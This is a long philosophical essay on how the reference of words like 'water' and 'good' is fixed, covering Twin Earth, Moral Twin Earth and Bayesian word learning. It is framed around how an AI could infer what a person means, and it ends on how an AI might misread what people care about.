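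This works only for thoughts Bob is having at the time. "I wanted water yesterday" can be false, because he might not have wanted water. The knowledge it gives him is also limited. A hiker lost in fog who says "I am here" is bound to be right too, but he doesn't know where he is.

### What was Bob thinking ten years ago?

Paul Boghossian pressed this problem in 1989 with a case philosophers call slow switching. Suppose Bob was moved to Twin Earth in his sleep, and has lived there so long that his "water" thoughts are now about XYZ. Someone tells him that he was moved, but not when, and asks which liquid he was thinking about on a particular afternoon ten years ago. He remembers the afternoon clearly but can't say. Boghossian argued that if people once knew something and no longer know it, they must have forgotten it. Bob hasn't forgotten anything, so by this argument he didn't know which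 liquid he was thinking about even at the time.

Bob may be able to use the rule in his head to work out from his surroundings which liquid "water" refers to, but the rule doesn't help him here because he would need to know where he was that afternoon.

Peter Ludlow answered in 1995 that Bob *has* forgotten something. If a thought's content depends on the thinker's surroundings, a memory's content does too, so moving may have changed what Bob's memories are about. An externalist should expect this, but it is strange that someone could forget something just by living somewhere else, with no failure in the brain.

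Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens gave a different reply in 1994. They distinguished knowing what one is thinking from knowing whether two of one's thoughts have the same content. By Burge's argument, Bob has the first kind of knowledge and lacks only the second. But people use the second kind whenever they reason, as Boghossian later emphasised. For example, Bob remembers swimming in a lake of water as a child, sees that there is water in his glass, and concludes that the lake and the glass contained the same liquid. If his memory is still about H2O and his perception is about XYZ, he has made a logical mistake that he could not detect however careful he was.

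This can also happen on Earth. British governments used "billion" for a million million until 1974, when they switched to a thousand million. A newspaper reader who knew only that a billion was a huge number, and relied on others for its exact value, could have gone from one meaning to the other without noticing. If she now remembers a cost of "a billion pounds" from 1960 and compares it with a billion today, she may be off by a factor of a thousand. She would have to look up the word's history to find out.

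### Can Bob prove that water exists?

Michael McKinsey argued in 1991 that if externalism were true, people could learn too much by reflection. Applied to Bob, his argument is:

1. Bob can know by reflection alone that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. If externalism is true, he can also know by reflection alone that he couldn't think this unless water existed.
3. So if externalism is true, he can know by reflection alone that water exists.

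We can find out whether water exists only by looking, so McKinsey concluded that externalism is incompatible with the ordinary view that we have special access to our own thoughts.

The second step is the easiest to reject. Eighteenth-century chemists had thoughts about phlogiston, a substance they believed burning things gave off, although it didn't exist. Bob needs to know that "water" isn't like "phlogiston". On Boghossian's imaginary planet Dry Earth, people seem to see and drink a clear liquid, but it is a collective illusion. Bob would have to rule this out before he could conclude that his thought depends on a real liquid, and he can't do that by reflection. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* supports this reply, since it denies that anyone can tell by reflection alone that the concept of water requires a particular kind of environment. The two-dimensional account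 also fits this reply, because Bob's rule applies even to a world with no watery stuff, where it gives "water" no referent. Having the rule therefore doesn't guarantee that there is any water.

McKinsey could weaken the second step. Burge allowed that someone might have the concept of water in a world without water, for example by learning it from other people's theories. Perhaps Bob can know by reflection that either water or other speakers exist. It would still be surprising if he could prove that by reflection alone.

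Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept that the conclusion follows but deny that the argument gives Bob a reason to believe it. A zoo visitor who sees a zebra can't use what she sees to show that the animal isn't a cleverly painted mule, because she took that for granted when she trusted her eyes. Similarly, when Bob says what he is thinking, he takes it for granted that his word has a normal source. A few philosophers, including Sarah Sawyer, instead accept that reflection can give people knowledge of the world. If they are right, someone who doubted that water exists could settle the matter by thinking about it, which is hard to believe.

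Jeff Speaks raised a similar objection to two-dimensional semantics, arguing that it implies people can know by reflection that certain individuals exist. Elliott, McQueen and Weber defend the theory against this objection in *Epistemic Two-Dimensionalism and Arguments from Epistemic Misclassification*.

### The brain in a vat

In 1981 Putnam himself drew a conclusion about the world from externalism. He imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, connected to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. It has never had any contact with a real vat or with anybody who has. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its word "vat" can't refer to real vats, for the same reason that Oscar's "water" couldn't refer to XYZ. At most it refers to the vats in the simulation, or to whatever in the computer produces them. But in the simulation the brain has a body and isn't in a vat,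 so its sentence is false. If Bob has an ordinary body, the sentence is false when he says it too, so nobody can say it truly.

The argument doesn't cover a brain that someone removed from its body and put in a vat last night. The brain's words "brain" and "vat" would still refer to real brains and vats, just as Bob's "water" still refers to H2O in his first week on Twin Earth, so it could correctly say that it is a brain in a vat.

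Bob also can't go straight from "my sentence 'I am a brain in a vat' is false" to "I am not a brain in a vat". He needs to know that if he is a brain in a vat, his sentence is true. This is less trivial than it sounds, because a brain in a vat could say the same words and would mean something else by them. Slow switching raises the same doubt about how much someone knows when he can repeat his own words correctly but can't tell which of two things they are about. Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that if Putnam is right, a sceptic can worry instead that he lacks the concepts to think the truth about his own situation. The sceptic might also ask whether his experiences have a cause quite unlike anything he imagines. Putnam's argument probably doesn't answer this worry, because "cause" may not depend on particular surroundings in the way that "vat" does.

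### Asking Bob

When someone asks Bob what he means by "water", he can say that he means water. He will be right, but a visitor from Twin Earth who uses the same word for XYZ will learn nothing from his answer. Bob can do better by describing the liquid, pointing to some, or explaining that he would trust a chemist's judgment over his own. He can also say what he would conclude if the river turned out to contain something else. These answers are useful, but they can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Janice Dowell and Andrew Melnyk that people may judge an imagined case differently from how they would judge it if they faced it. Bob might insist that XYZ isn't water when he is only imagining it, but no longer want to say so after drinking it for a month.

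Bob can't tell by reflection what the liquid he calls "water" is made of, whether the word refers to something different than it did when he was young, or whether the people he relies on for the meaning of "arthritis" have changed how they use it. To find out, someone would have to test the river, look into where Bob has lived, and ask the doctors.

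## Do words such as "good" get their reference the way "water" does?

A chemist can test whether something Bob calls "water" is water, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a nurse did something good by staying after her shift. Some philosophers still think that "good" picks out a property much as "water" picks out H2O, and that investigation could reveal which property it is. They are called naturalists because they hold that moral properties are natural properties or reduce to them. In an overview of the debate, McPherson notes that people who believe in moral facts might hope simply to adopt the best theory of ordinary descriptive words.

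### Definition and discovery

Will Sawin introduced Bob and the AI to argue that some statements about what should be done can't be reduced by definition to statements about the physical world. He considers a person who reasons from what they see to what they will do. The last step is "so I should do this". Sawin thinks this means something different from "I think I should do this" or "I would think so if I were smarter".

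The comparison with "water" is meant to make it easier to see the mistake of confusing a test for something with the meaning of the word for it. Bob's considered verdict can be a test for water without being what he means by "water". Similarly, an AI might find out what Bob should do by working out what he would decide with unlimited time and intelligence. But when Bob wonders whether he should lend his brother money, he isn't trying to predict his own decision.

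The comparison with "water" is limited. "This is water" is about the liquid in Bob's glass, which is part of the physical world, and not about anything in Bob's head. If "I should lend him the money" isn't about anything in Bob's head either, it is less obvious what it is about.

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good" can't be defined in natural terms, because the question of whether something is good stays open. Someone who knows that a party gave everyone pleasure, for example, can still sensibly ask whether it was good. Many naturalists now accept that "good" can't be defined this way, but reply that "water" can't be defined as "H2O" either, although water is H2O. In *Normative reference as a normative question*, Golub thinks this kind of naturalism is arguably immune to Moore's argument. If so, even if Sawin is right about definitions, goodness could still be a natural property that people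 have to discover.

### Causal regulation

The American philosopher Richard Boyd developed such a view in 1988. He held that a moral word refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use in the right way. H2O regulates Bob's use of "water" because it is usually what prompts him to say the word, and because when he calls gin "water", he can taste his mistake. Boyd's general rule, which Golub quotes, is roughly that a word refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind.

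Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship and control over one's own life. If Bob praises a strict school and then sees that its pupils are lonely and miserable, he may stop calling it good. Through many corrections like this, human needs could shape how he uses the word, even if he never thinks of goodness as a matter of needs. This influence can be imperfect, as long as it gives speakers enough access to goodness for their moral knowledge to grow.

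### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's story as an objection to Boyd. They imagined a Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants speak a language that sounds like English and use "good" and "right" as we do, to evaluate actions, people and institutions. But a different natural property regulates their use of these words. Suppose "right" tracks whether an action produces the most happiness on Earth, and whether it obeys Kant's rule against acting on principles that one couldn't want everyone to follow on Moral Twin Earth.

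Suppose a doctor lies to a dying man to spare him distress. Bob says the lie was right, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it wasn't.

1. If causal regulation fixes reference, Bob's "right" refers to producing the most happiness, and the visitor's "right" refers to obeying Kant's rule.
2. Bob and the visitor could then both be speaking truly, just as someone from Putnam's Twin Earth speaks truly when he says "water isn't H2O".
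3. But Bob and the visitor seem to disagree about whether the lie was right. They don't seem to be talking past each other.
4. So "right" has the same meaning and reference for both of them.
5. So causal regulation doesn't fix the reference of "right".

Travellers who argued about whether water is H2O would stop once they learned that their rivers held different liquids, but Bob and the visitor could learn exactly which properties regulate their words and still go on arguing about the doctor.

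Step 4 is open to doubt, because people can disagree without contradicting each other. David Copp points out that Bob and the visitor might have conflicting attitudes, one for the lie and the other against it. Two bidders at an auction also conflict, though neither has said anything false. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggested in 2013 that such disputes may be about how to use a word. Golub thinks a mere conflict of attitudes is too weak to explain their disagreement, because Bob and the visitor seem to disagree about what is true.

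### What is the intuition worth?

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, denies that the intuition in step 3 is evidence about what moral words mean. In Putnam's story, people judge whether their own word "water" applies to XYZ. In the moral version, they judge whether a word in a foreign language means the same as one of theirs. Horgan and Timmons make this difference hard to notice by writing that the foreigners use the terms "good" and "right". Dowell rewrites the story with "R" as the foreign word, and asks why English speakers should be able to tell whether it means the same as "right".

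They don't need that ability to speak English. Dowell cites research on word learning, which found that the average child learns roughly ten new words a day, many from a single encounter, and knows about 60,000 by the end of high school. Children learn moral words early. It is hard to believe that each child who learns "right" also learns which similarities would make a word in an imaginary language mean the same thing.

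Dowell suggests that naturalists could adopt Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a word refers to whatever has kept its use stable. A speaker only needs a way to track the referent that works often enough in familiar surroundings. For example, a blind toddler may recognise water by its taste and feel, and a sighted one by the look of the sea. Neither method would work everywhere, and neither child knows what makes a foreign word a translation of "water". On this theory, speakers could feel sure that they disagree with people on Moral Twin Earth and be wrong. The theory also doesn't rely on people's judgments about XYZ. Millikan agrees with Putnam that XYZ wasn't water in 1750, but her reason is that it had played no part in stabilising the word's use on Earth.

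Dowell's objection works well against judgments about translation, but the difference between "good" and "water" also appears when Bob only uses his own words. Suppose psychologists show him that his use of "good" follows whatever his neighbours admire. He would be more likely to conclude that he had been judging badly than that goodness is being admired by his neighbours. If chemists show him that his use of "water" follows H2O, he has no similar reason to think that he has been making mistakes. A follower of Millikan could dismiss Bob's reaction too, but might then have to say that whatever his neighbours admire is good, even if Bob can't recognise it.

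### One referent for both planets

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson respond to Moral Twin Earth with reference magnetism, the idea that words tend to refer to the more natural of the available properties. If one moral property is natural enough, "right" could refer to it on both planets, and one community would be wrong more often than the other.

Lewis's way of balancing truth against naturalness shows what this would take. Suppose each community accepts 100 sentences about what is right. As in the example about gin, a candidate referent gets one point against it for each of those sentences it would make false, and one for every 100 connectives in its definition. The numbers are invented.

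| Candidate for "right" | Connectives | Points against on Earth | Points against on Moral Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the most happiness | 1,000 | 5 false + 10 = 15 | 20 false + 10 = 30 |
| Obeying Kant's rule | 4,000 | 20 false + 40 = 60 | 5 false + 40 = 45 |

"Right" then refers to producing the most happiness on both planets, and the visitor is mistaken about the doctor. But if Kant's rule needed only 2,000 connectives, it would win on Moral Twin Earth by 25 points to 30, and the two communities would again mean different things by "right". The word refers to the more natural property only if that property's advantage in naturalness is large enough to outweigh how people actually use the word. Nobody has written either definition, and both would have to describe a great deal of human psychology, so it isn't obvious that one would be much shorter.

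The reply also assumes that some properties are objectively privileged. Dasgupta, in *Realism and the Absence of Value*, doubts this and suggests returning to a view like Nelson Goodman's, that the world is a "structureless mess" and people impose their own categories on it. If so, neither moral property has an advantage that could settle the reference of "right". Dasgupta's challenge to explain why natural properties matter is especially awkward in ethics, because telling the visitor that happiness has the shorter definition wouldn't give him much reason to start approving of lies. Sider defends objectivity against alternatives that are much less natural, so his defense helps here only if Kant's rule is much less natural than producing happiness.

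### Can someone without morals find the referent?

Boyd's own theory may deal with Moral Twin Earth better than Horgan and Timmons supposed. It counts only those causes of people's moral talk that tend to make what they say true. Pekka Väyrynen uses this condition to defend the causal theory, and *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* concludes that the theory isn't vulnerable to the objection. The two communities disagree about fundamental principles, but they may agree about most particular cases, such as cruelty to children or helping a stranger. If most of these judgments are true, the same property may explain why they are true in both communities, and "right" could refer to that property.

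Someone still has to work out whether the property "good" refers to is producing happiness, obeying Kant's rule, or something else. Golub argues that this requires moral assumptions, since one has to know which moral judgments are true. Boyd thought it didn't. He imagined non-human linguists with no moral commitments studying human languages, and held that they could in principle find out what "good" refers to. They would look for the property that best explains what people have achieved by talking about what is good. An AI with no moral commitments of its own would be in the same position as these linguists.

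Golub doubts that the linguists could identify the achievements. Suppose moral talk in a town has led to fewer fights and more obedience to the mayor. The linguists have to decide whether the obedience is an achievement. If they decide for themselves, they are making a moral judgment. If they accept the townspeople's opinion, what "good" refers to will depend on local beliefs, and the visitor and Bob may again both be right.

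Golub also describes a community whose moral code is built on preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. Its members make radically different moral judgments from ours, though they use moral words to guide action and criticism in the same way. Golub thinks these people disagree with us about what is wrong. But if we are largely right about morality, wrongness can't be what regulates their use of "wrong", because they so rarely apply the word to things that are wrong.

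Other naturalists accept that finding out what moral words refer to requires some moral philosophy. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued in 1997 that a moral word refers to a property only if the property regulates the word's use and the best moral theory treats it as significant. McPherson objected that the phrase "the best moral theory" might refer to different theories on the two planets. Golub replies that the referent depends on which theory is in fact best, not on which one each community calls best. The honour community is a harder case for Sayre-McCord, because he accepts that if goodness doesn't regulate a community's use of "good", its members don't mean what we mean by the word.

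David Brink drops the causal condition. He holds that people who use "right" intend to pick out whatever makes actions justifiable to other people, and that identifying it is the task of moral theory. The honour community can then share our intention and still be badly wrong about which actions are justifiable. Golub objects that the same problem arises again, because Brink still has to explain what makes the honour community's concept of being justifiable the same as ours.

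Golub identifies moral concepts by what people do with them. On this view, "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of actions with a certain property, together with the belief that lying has it. The property can differ between speakers. A utilitarian may disapprove of actions that reduce happiness, and an egoist of actions that harm his own interests. They share the concept because it guides their choices and their criticism of others in the same way. Asking what "wrong" refers to is then just asking which actions are wrong, and only moral argument can answer that. Golub accepts that people may therefore be deeply ignorant of what their own moral words refer to, and that these words refer in a different way from ordinary descriptive words.

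Timothy Williamson rejects special treatment for moral words. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) describes Williamson's 2025 book as defending a realist, externalist and "anti-exceptionalist" account of value. On this account, people often state truths about value that don't depend on anyone's mind, and they know many of these truths. Clarke-Doane agrees that realism about value takes little to establish, or at least no more than realism about other high-level properties. But Williamson's account is also anti-reductive, so someone who accepts it shouldn't expect a formula for goodness like the one for water.

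### Bob's "good"

If Boyd is right, an AI could in principle find out what Bob's "good" refers to by studying Bob, his community and human needs, just as it might find out what "water" refers to by studying rivers. On Golub's view, the same research could show that Bob has the ordinary concept of goodness, because it would show how the word guides his choices and his criticism of others. But to learn what the word refers to, the AI would also have to work out what is good. The codebreaker, by contrast, learned which ship "Falcon" refers to without learning what concept its users had.

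The AI also couldn't defer to experts as it could with "arthritis". Burge's patient gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him, but if a professor of ethics told Bob that the nurse had done nothing good, he would want to hear an argument.

When Bob learns that he has been following his neighbours, his reaction gives us good reason to doubt that causes alone determine what "good" refers to. Further facts about his surroundings are still useful to the AI, because many of his moral judgments depend on them. For example, Bob will take back what he said about the nurse if the AI discovers that she stayed late to steal medicine. But if it discovers only that his neighbours' admiration regulates his use of "good", it has learned something about why he uses the word as he does, and he can still ask whether the people they admire are good.

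## How could an AI infer the referent from what Bob says and does?

Children learn what "water" refers to without knowing any theory of reference. They hear the word while someone runs a bath or fills a cup, and soon they use it much as adults do. An AI that watches and questions Bob has far more evidence of the same sort, but it still needs a way to infer the referent from it.

### Too many possible meanings

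A picture made of three dots, each black or white, can look eight different ways. A new word could apply to any set of these pictures, so it has 2^8 = 256 possible meanings. A learner who thinks all 256 equally likely gets very little help from examples. Even after she learns whether the word applies to seven of the pictures, two meanings remain. They differ only on the eighth, and the examples she has seen give her no reason to prefer either one.

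Wentworth and Lorell, in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, apply this kind of counting to a child. They suppose that what she sees amounts to a million bits, and that any yes-or-no function of those bits could be a word's meaning. She could then see 2^1,000,000 different things, and a word could apply or not apply to each, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible meanings. To single out one, she would need 2^1,000,000 bits of information. That number has about 301,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so she could never see enough examples if each gives her one bit.

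Wentworth's earlier version, *Background: The Language-Learning Argument*, uses the word "apple" and a one-megabyte image. The image contains eight million bits, so the number of bits the child needs has about 2.4 million digits. Wentworth says toddlers need only one to three apples, citing "people with kids". Better evidence that children learn quickly comes from a 1978 experiment described in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007). An adult showed children a blue tray and an olive green one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many children worked out which colour "chromium" meant from one or two such requests, and about half still remembered it some five weeks later.

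Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a word can't have nearly so many possible meanings. They think children sort the world into categories before they have words for them, so children only need to find out which category a word goes with. Wentworth and Lorell explain which categories these are using natural latents, which are roughly variables that different minds would find in the same data.

The conclusion is slightly stronger than the argument supports. Children could also learn words if each word had an immense number of possible meanings but they considered nearly all of them very unlikely. If a friend who could be anywhere in the galaxy sends the message "I'm on the moon", you can find them if you both come from Earth and think of the same moon first. The friend could have described any other place with a longer message. Similarly, people can introduce a word for all dogs plus one particular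 horse, but they have to explain it because nobody would guess it from examples.

Machines need such expectations too. A commenter on Wentworth's piece pointed out that a neural network with a trillion parameters of 64 bits each can represent at most 2^(64 trillion) functions. This is a tiny fraction of the 2^(2^8,000,000) that Wentworth counts, so whoever designs the network rules out almost every possible meaning before training starts. Bob's meaning may not be among those that remain.

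A learner with enough prior knowledge may need fewer than one example per word. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues cite research in which people learned more new concepts than they saw examples. They add that these results relied on strong assumptions about what the learners already knew and could do.

### Three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum explain how expectations and examples work together. Someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep", a made-up word that might refer to Dalmatians, dogs or animals. The learner then sees three more feps, all Dalmatians. All four fit all three meanings, but four Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word covered every dog. The learner should therefore think that "fep" probably refers only to Dalmatians.

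The two main older accounts of word learning have trouble explaining this. On one account, learners only eliminate meanings that don't fit, so the extra Dalmatians should make no difference, because they don't rule anything out. On the other, learners associate a word with the features they see, so they can't decide between dogs and Dalmatians, since every fep so far has had the features of both.

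Xu and Tenenbaum use Bayes' rule instead. The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible meaning *h*. She assumes that the examples come at random from the things the word covers. If *h* covers |*h*| things, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/|*h*|, and the chance of drawing *n* particular examples is (1/|*h*|)^*n*. After seeing them, she should believe in each meaning in proportion to

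prior probability of *h* × (1/|*h*|)^*n*

or not at all if one of the examples falls outside *h*. Meanings that cover fewer things therefore gain on the others with each example that fits.

The prior keeps the learner from settling on too narrow a meaning. If every possible collection of things had the same prior probability, the best meaning would always be the collection of examples seen so far, and the learner would never apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum therefore assign zero prior probability to nearly all collections and keep only a tree of nested categories, such as Dalmatians within dogs within animals. This also excludes detached and undetached dog parts. A similar restriction may explain why children don't worry about the interpretations that troubled Quine's linguist, but it doesn't show that those interpretations are wrong.

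To test the theory, Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 adults to help a puppet called Mr Frog, who spoke a different language. The adults saw either one or three examples of a new word and picked the other things it applied to from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Two groups of 36 children aged three and four did similar tasks with toys. In the second group, the experimenter named either one toy three times or three toys once each, so the children heard the word equally often.

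| Learners and examples | Same narrow kind (e.g. Dalmatians, terriers) | Same ordinary kind (e.g. other dogs) | Same broad kind (e.g. other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Second group of children, one example | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Second group of children, three of one narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

The percentages show how often participants applied the word to each sort of item. With three examples of one narrow kind, both adults and children mostly stopped applying the word to other things of the same ordinary kind. The second group of children heard the word equally often with one example or three, so they seem to have responded to the number of examples and not just to repetitions of the word. With only one example, children were much less inclined than adults to extend the word to the ordinary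 kind, so people may learn to prefer the ordinary kind from experience with words.

Other psychologists dispute the explanation. *Learning words in space and time* (Spencer, Perone and colleagues, 2011) looked for mechanisms of attention and memory behind the effect. According to *Still Suspicious*, it argued that the effect occurs only when learners see the examples at the same time. But *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)* (Goldberg, Emberson and Treves, 2015) found the effect whether the examples appeared together or one after another. *Non-Bayesian noun generalization in 3- to 5-year-old children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2014) rejects the Bayesian account of how young children extend nouns. An AI can use Bayes' rule even if children don't, so how children extend nouns matters less here.

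### Bob's liquids

This example applies the method to Bob, using made-up numbers. The AI considers whether his word "water" means water, clear liquids or all liquids. Bob comes across 200 kinds of liquid, of which 40 are clear and ten are kinds of water, such as tap water and rain. The AI gives the three meanings prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and then hears Bob call tap water "water".

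| Meaning | Kinds covered | Prior | Prior × 1/size | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.984 |
| clear liquids | 40 | 0.3 | 0.0075 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| all liquids | 200 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

The AI divides each number in the fourth column by the column's total, 0.0395, to get the probabilities after one example. After three examples of water, it can be fairly sure that Bob doesn't mean all clear liquids, even though he has never told it so.

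The formula is too strict about mistakes. If Bob once calls a glass of gin "water", the probability that his word means water drops to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. So the AI should allow for slips, perhaps by assuming that one use in a hundred refers to a liquid picked at random from the 200. If the gin comes after only three examples of water, "clear liquids" becomes the most likely meaning, with a probability of about 0.88. If it comes after ten, the AI can still be more than 99.9 per cent sure that Bob's word means water and that the gin was a mistake, without having to consider what he would say if he had unlimited time to think.

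Bob's behaviour can also reveal his mistakes. Xu and Tenenbaum mention an experiment in which an adult said "Let's glip the doll", did one thing to it and exclaimed "Oops!", then did another and exclaimed "There!" Children understood that "glipping" was the second action. If Bob sips the gin, pulls a face and says "oops", the AI can infer that he was wrong to call it "water". His "oops" is also evidence that "water" doesn't mean "whatever Bob calls 'water'".

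The AI also has to consider how it got its examples. An earlier study found that people extended a word more narrowly when the example was presented by a teacher who knew the word than when it was presented by someone who didn't. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank set out to replicate that study in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, and across five experiments they found the same effect, though a smaller one. The effect makes sense because only someone who knows the word can choose examples from its extension.

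The same applies when the AI chooses the samples. If it holds up a glass of tap water and asks whether this is water, Bob will say yes on any of the three meanings, so his answer leaves the probabilities at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If it holds up vodka and he says no, he rules out both wider meanings, provided he always answers correctly. If he answers such questions wrongly one time in twenty, his "no" still raises the probability of "water" from 0.3 to about 0.89. The AI therefore learns most by asking about samples on which the likely meanings disagree.

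### Where more samples stop helping

The first row of the table treats water as one meaning, but it should list two, H2O and watery stuff. If the AI divides the prior probability of 0.3 equally between them, each starts at 0.15. Both cover the same ten kinds of liquid around Bob, so any sample is equally likely under either meaning. After three samples each has a probability of 0.492, and after a million each has 0.5. If the AI had started out thinking H2O twice as likely as watery stuff, it would still think so after a million samples.

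Bob's samples of H2O don't favour H2O over watery stuff as the meaning of "water". He has never been near any XYZ, so he would have called only H2O "water" whichever of the two he meant. An AI would therefore be wrong to count against watery stuff the fact that it also includes XYZ. If Twin Earth had another ten kinds of XYZ, for example, watery stuff would have a size of 20 and H2O a size of 10, and the AI would wrongly calculate that ten samples of H2O favour H2O by 1,024 to 1. Similarly, a child who learns "fep" at a kennel that keeps only Dalmatians shouldn't conclude that the word excludes other dogs.

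Lewis's account of naturalness suggests that the AI could start with a strong preference for H2O over watery stuff, because H2O has the shorter definition. But nothing Bob does on Earth would support or undermine that preference. Xu and Tenenbaum instead favour meanings that cover groups of things that stand out, because people tend to name such groups, and standing out is a fairly good sign of a natural kind. This is a reason to prefer water to the class of clear liquids, but not to prefer H2O to watery stuff, because on Earth the same liquid stands out either way. Their experiments also tested only which things people apply a word to, and they warn that other aspects of meaning, such as the essence of what a word stands for, may not be so easy to learn from a few examples.

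To tell the two meanings apart, the AI has to find out how Bob reacts to unusual or imaginary cases. It could describe a river of XYZ, explain that his own rivers contain H2O, and ask whether the XYZ is water. Perhaps he is 90 per cent likely to say no if his word refers to H2O, and 20 per cent likely to say no if it refers to watery stuff. If he says no, the probability that his word refers to H2O rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82.

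The figures of 90 and 20 per cent are the hardest part. In the surveys about Twin Earth, people's answers varied with what the liquid was for, so the AI needs to know how Bob interpreted the question. Asking again in the same words won't help much, since he will probably give the same answer for the same reason. The figures also depend on what fixes reference. A careful "no" is nearly decisive if Bob's informed judgment settles what his word refers to, as Chalmers thinks it does in most cases, but it is weaker evidence if naturalness or a chain of speakers can override his judgment. The AI therefore needs at least a tentative answer to the philosophical question before it can interpret its data.

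The AI may learn less from what Bob does with XYZ than from what he says about it. If he drinks it happily and buys a case to take home, he evidently likes it. But he might still insist that it isn't water, just as someone who puts margarine on toast might insist that it isn't butter.

An AI using Bayes' rule also divides all its confidence among the meanings on its list, even if none of them is right. The list should therefore include, from the start, the possibilities that Bob uses "water" in both senses and that he has never settled on either. If he changes his mind about XYZ each time he thinks about it, he has probably never settled on a meaning.

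The AI doesn't need to resolve all this before it acts. If Bob asks for a glass of water, it can fill the glass from the tap whether he means H2O or any watery stuff, and questioning him about chemistry would be tiresome. But it should ask which he means before filling his pool with XYZ, which is watery but isn't H2O.

### Belief, reflection and the number 1027

The AI could also define the referent by Bob's opinions, as what he believes water is, what he should believe it is, or what he would believe it is on reflection. Two participants in the LessWrong discussion of Bob's case debated such definitions using the number 1027 instead, because people understand it better than they understand water.

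The three definitions come apart if Bob thinks that 1027 is a prime number. It is actually 13 × 79.

| Definition | "1027" | "water" |
|---|---|---|
| whatever fits everything Bob believes about it | nothing, since no number both follows 1026 and is prime | nothing, if he has even one false belief about water |
| whatever fits what he should believe | 1027, since the rules of arithmetic tell him to give up the belief that it is prime | depends on what "should" means |
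| whatever he would identify on reflection | 1027, once he has tried dividing it by 13 | depends on what he learns and on how he reasons about it |

Inferring what Bob means from what he should believe is harder with water than with numbers. Given the evidence available in 1750, the London laundress probably should have believed that water was an element, which is false. If "should" instead means that Bob's beliefs should be true, the AI can't correct them without already knowing which stuff they are about, which is what it was trying to find out.

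One participant thought an AI could find out what Bob means by "1027" from what he would conclude on reflection. The axioms of arithmetic, its basic rules, define the number by its place among the others. Bob follows these rules imperfectly, but if he were a mathematician, he could probably state them when asked. If he weren't, he would eventually work out the right ones after hearing arguments for different accounts of arithmetic.

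The other participant replied that no procedure, including this one, can produce 1027 itself, only a representation that somebody has to interpret. Someone who doesn't know what a page of axioms is for has no reason to check it for errors. Even 1027 objects lined up in a field only represent the number. The participant made one exception, for questions about what to do, because nobody has to interpret the procedure's answer if it leads directly to the right actions.

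These claims are compatible. Every answer to a question is a representation, including a chemist's report on Bob's river, so the second participant hasn't shown that reflection would lead to the wrong number. The point still matters for the AI, because it will receive Bob's considered verdict as more words. If he concludes that water is "the same stuff as we have at home", the AI has to work out what he counts as the same stuff. The exception for actions helps less than it seems to. Nobody needs to interpret anything when Bob asks for water and the AI hands him a glass of H2O, but the AI would have handed him the same glass if his word referred to any watery stuff.

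Reflection is also more reliable for numbers. Bob can check whether 1027 is prime without learning anything about the outside world, and everyone who does the division correctly gets the same answer. To decide whether XYZ is water, he needs to know some chemistry, and his answer may depend on whether he hears about molecules or swimming pools first.

The AI in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* waits for Bob to reflect. An AI that can't wait has to predict his verdict from what he has said and done so far. If it predicts that his verdict would depend on whether he hears about molecules or pools first, it should tell him both verdicts rather than pick the order that gives the answer it expected.

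## What if the AI divides up the world differently from Bob?

To infer what Bob meant by "water", the AI chose from a list of possible meanings, such as H2O and clear liquids. Somebody had to write that list in terms the AI could use. An AI that models the world in its own way, perhaps only as particles and fields, may have no entry that matches what Bob is talking about.

### Ghosts

A latent variable is a quantity in a model of the world that is inferred from observations rather than observed directly. For example, Bob sees a glint, feels something wet, and infers that there is water in the pond. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that what people care about is mostly latent variables. Bob may want people in a distant village to have clean water, although he will never meet them or find out whether they do. He wants their water to be clean, which isn't the same as wanting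 to believe that it is.

An AI that confused these could do a lot of harm. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. A genocide is under way in several of them, but she notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so she ranks only those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

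Watching what Bob does wouldn't prevent this mistake. Suppose he reads about two charities that dig wells, and concludes that the first has a 90 per cent chance of providing clean water and the second 60 per cent. He gives to the first. Someone who cared only about giving to the charity with the better evidence would do the same. More generally, suppose Bob chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value of *u*(*x*), where *x* is a latent variable and *o* is everything he has observed. We can define

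*v*(*o*, *a*) = the expected value of *u*(*x*), given *o* and *a*

and *v* will recommend exactly the same actions without mentioning *x*. Bob's behaviour therefore fits both caring about the water and caring about the evidence for it.

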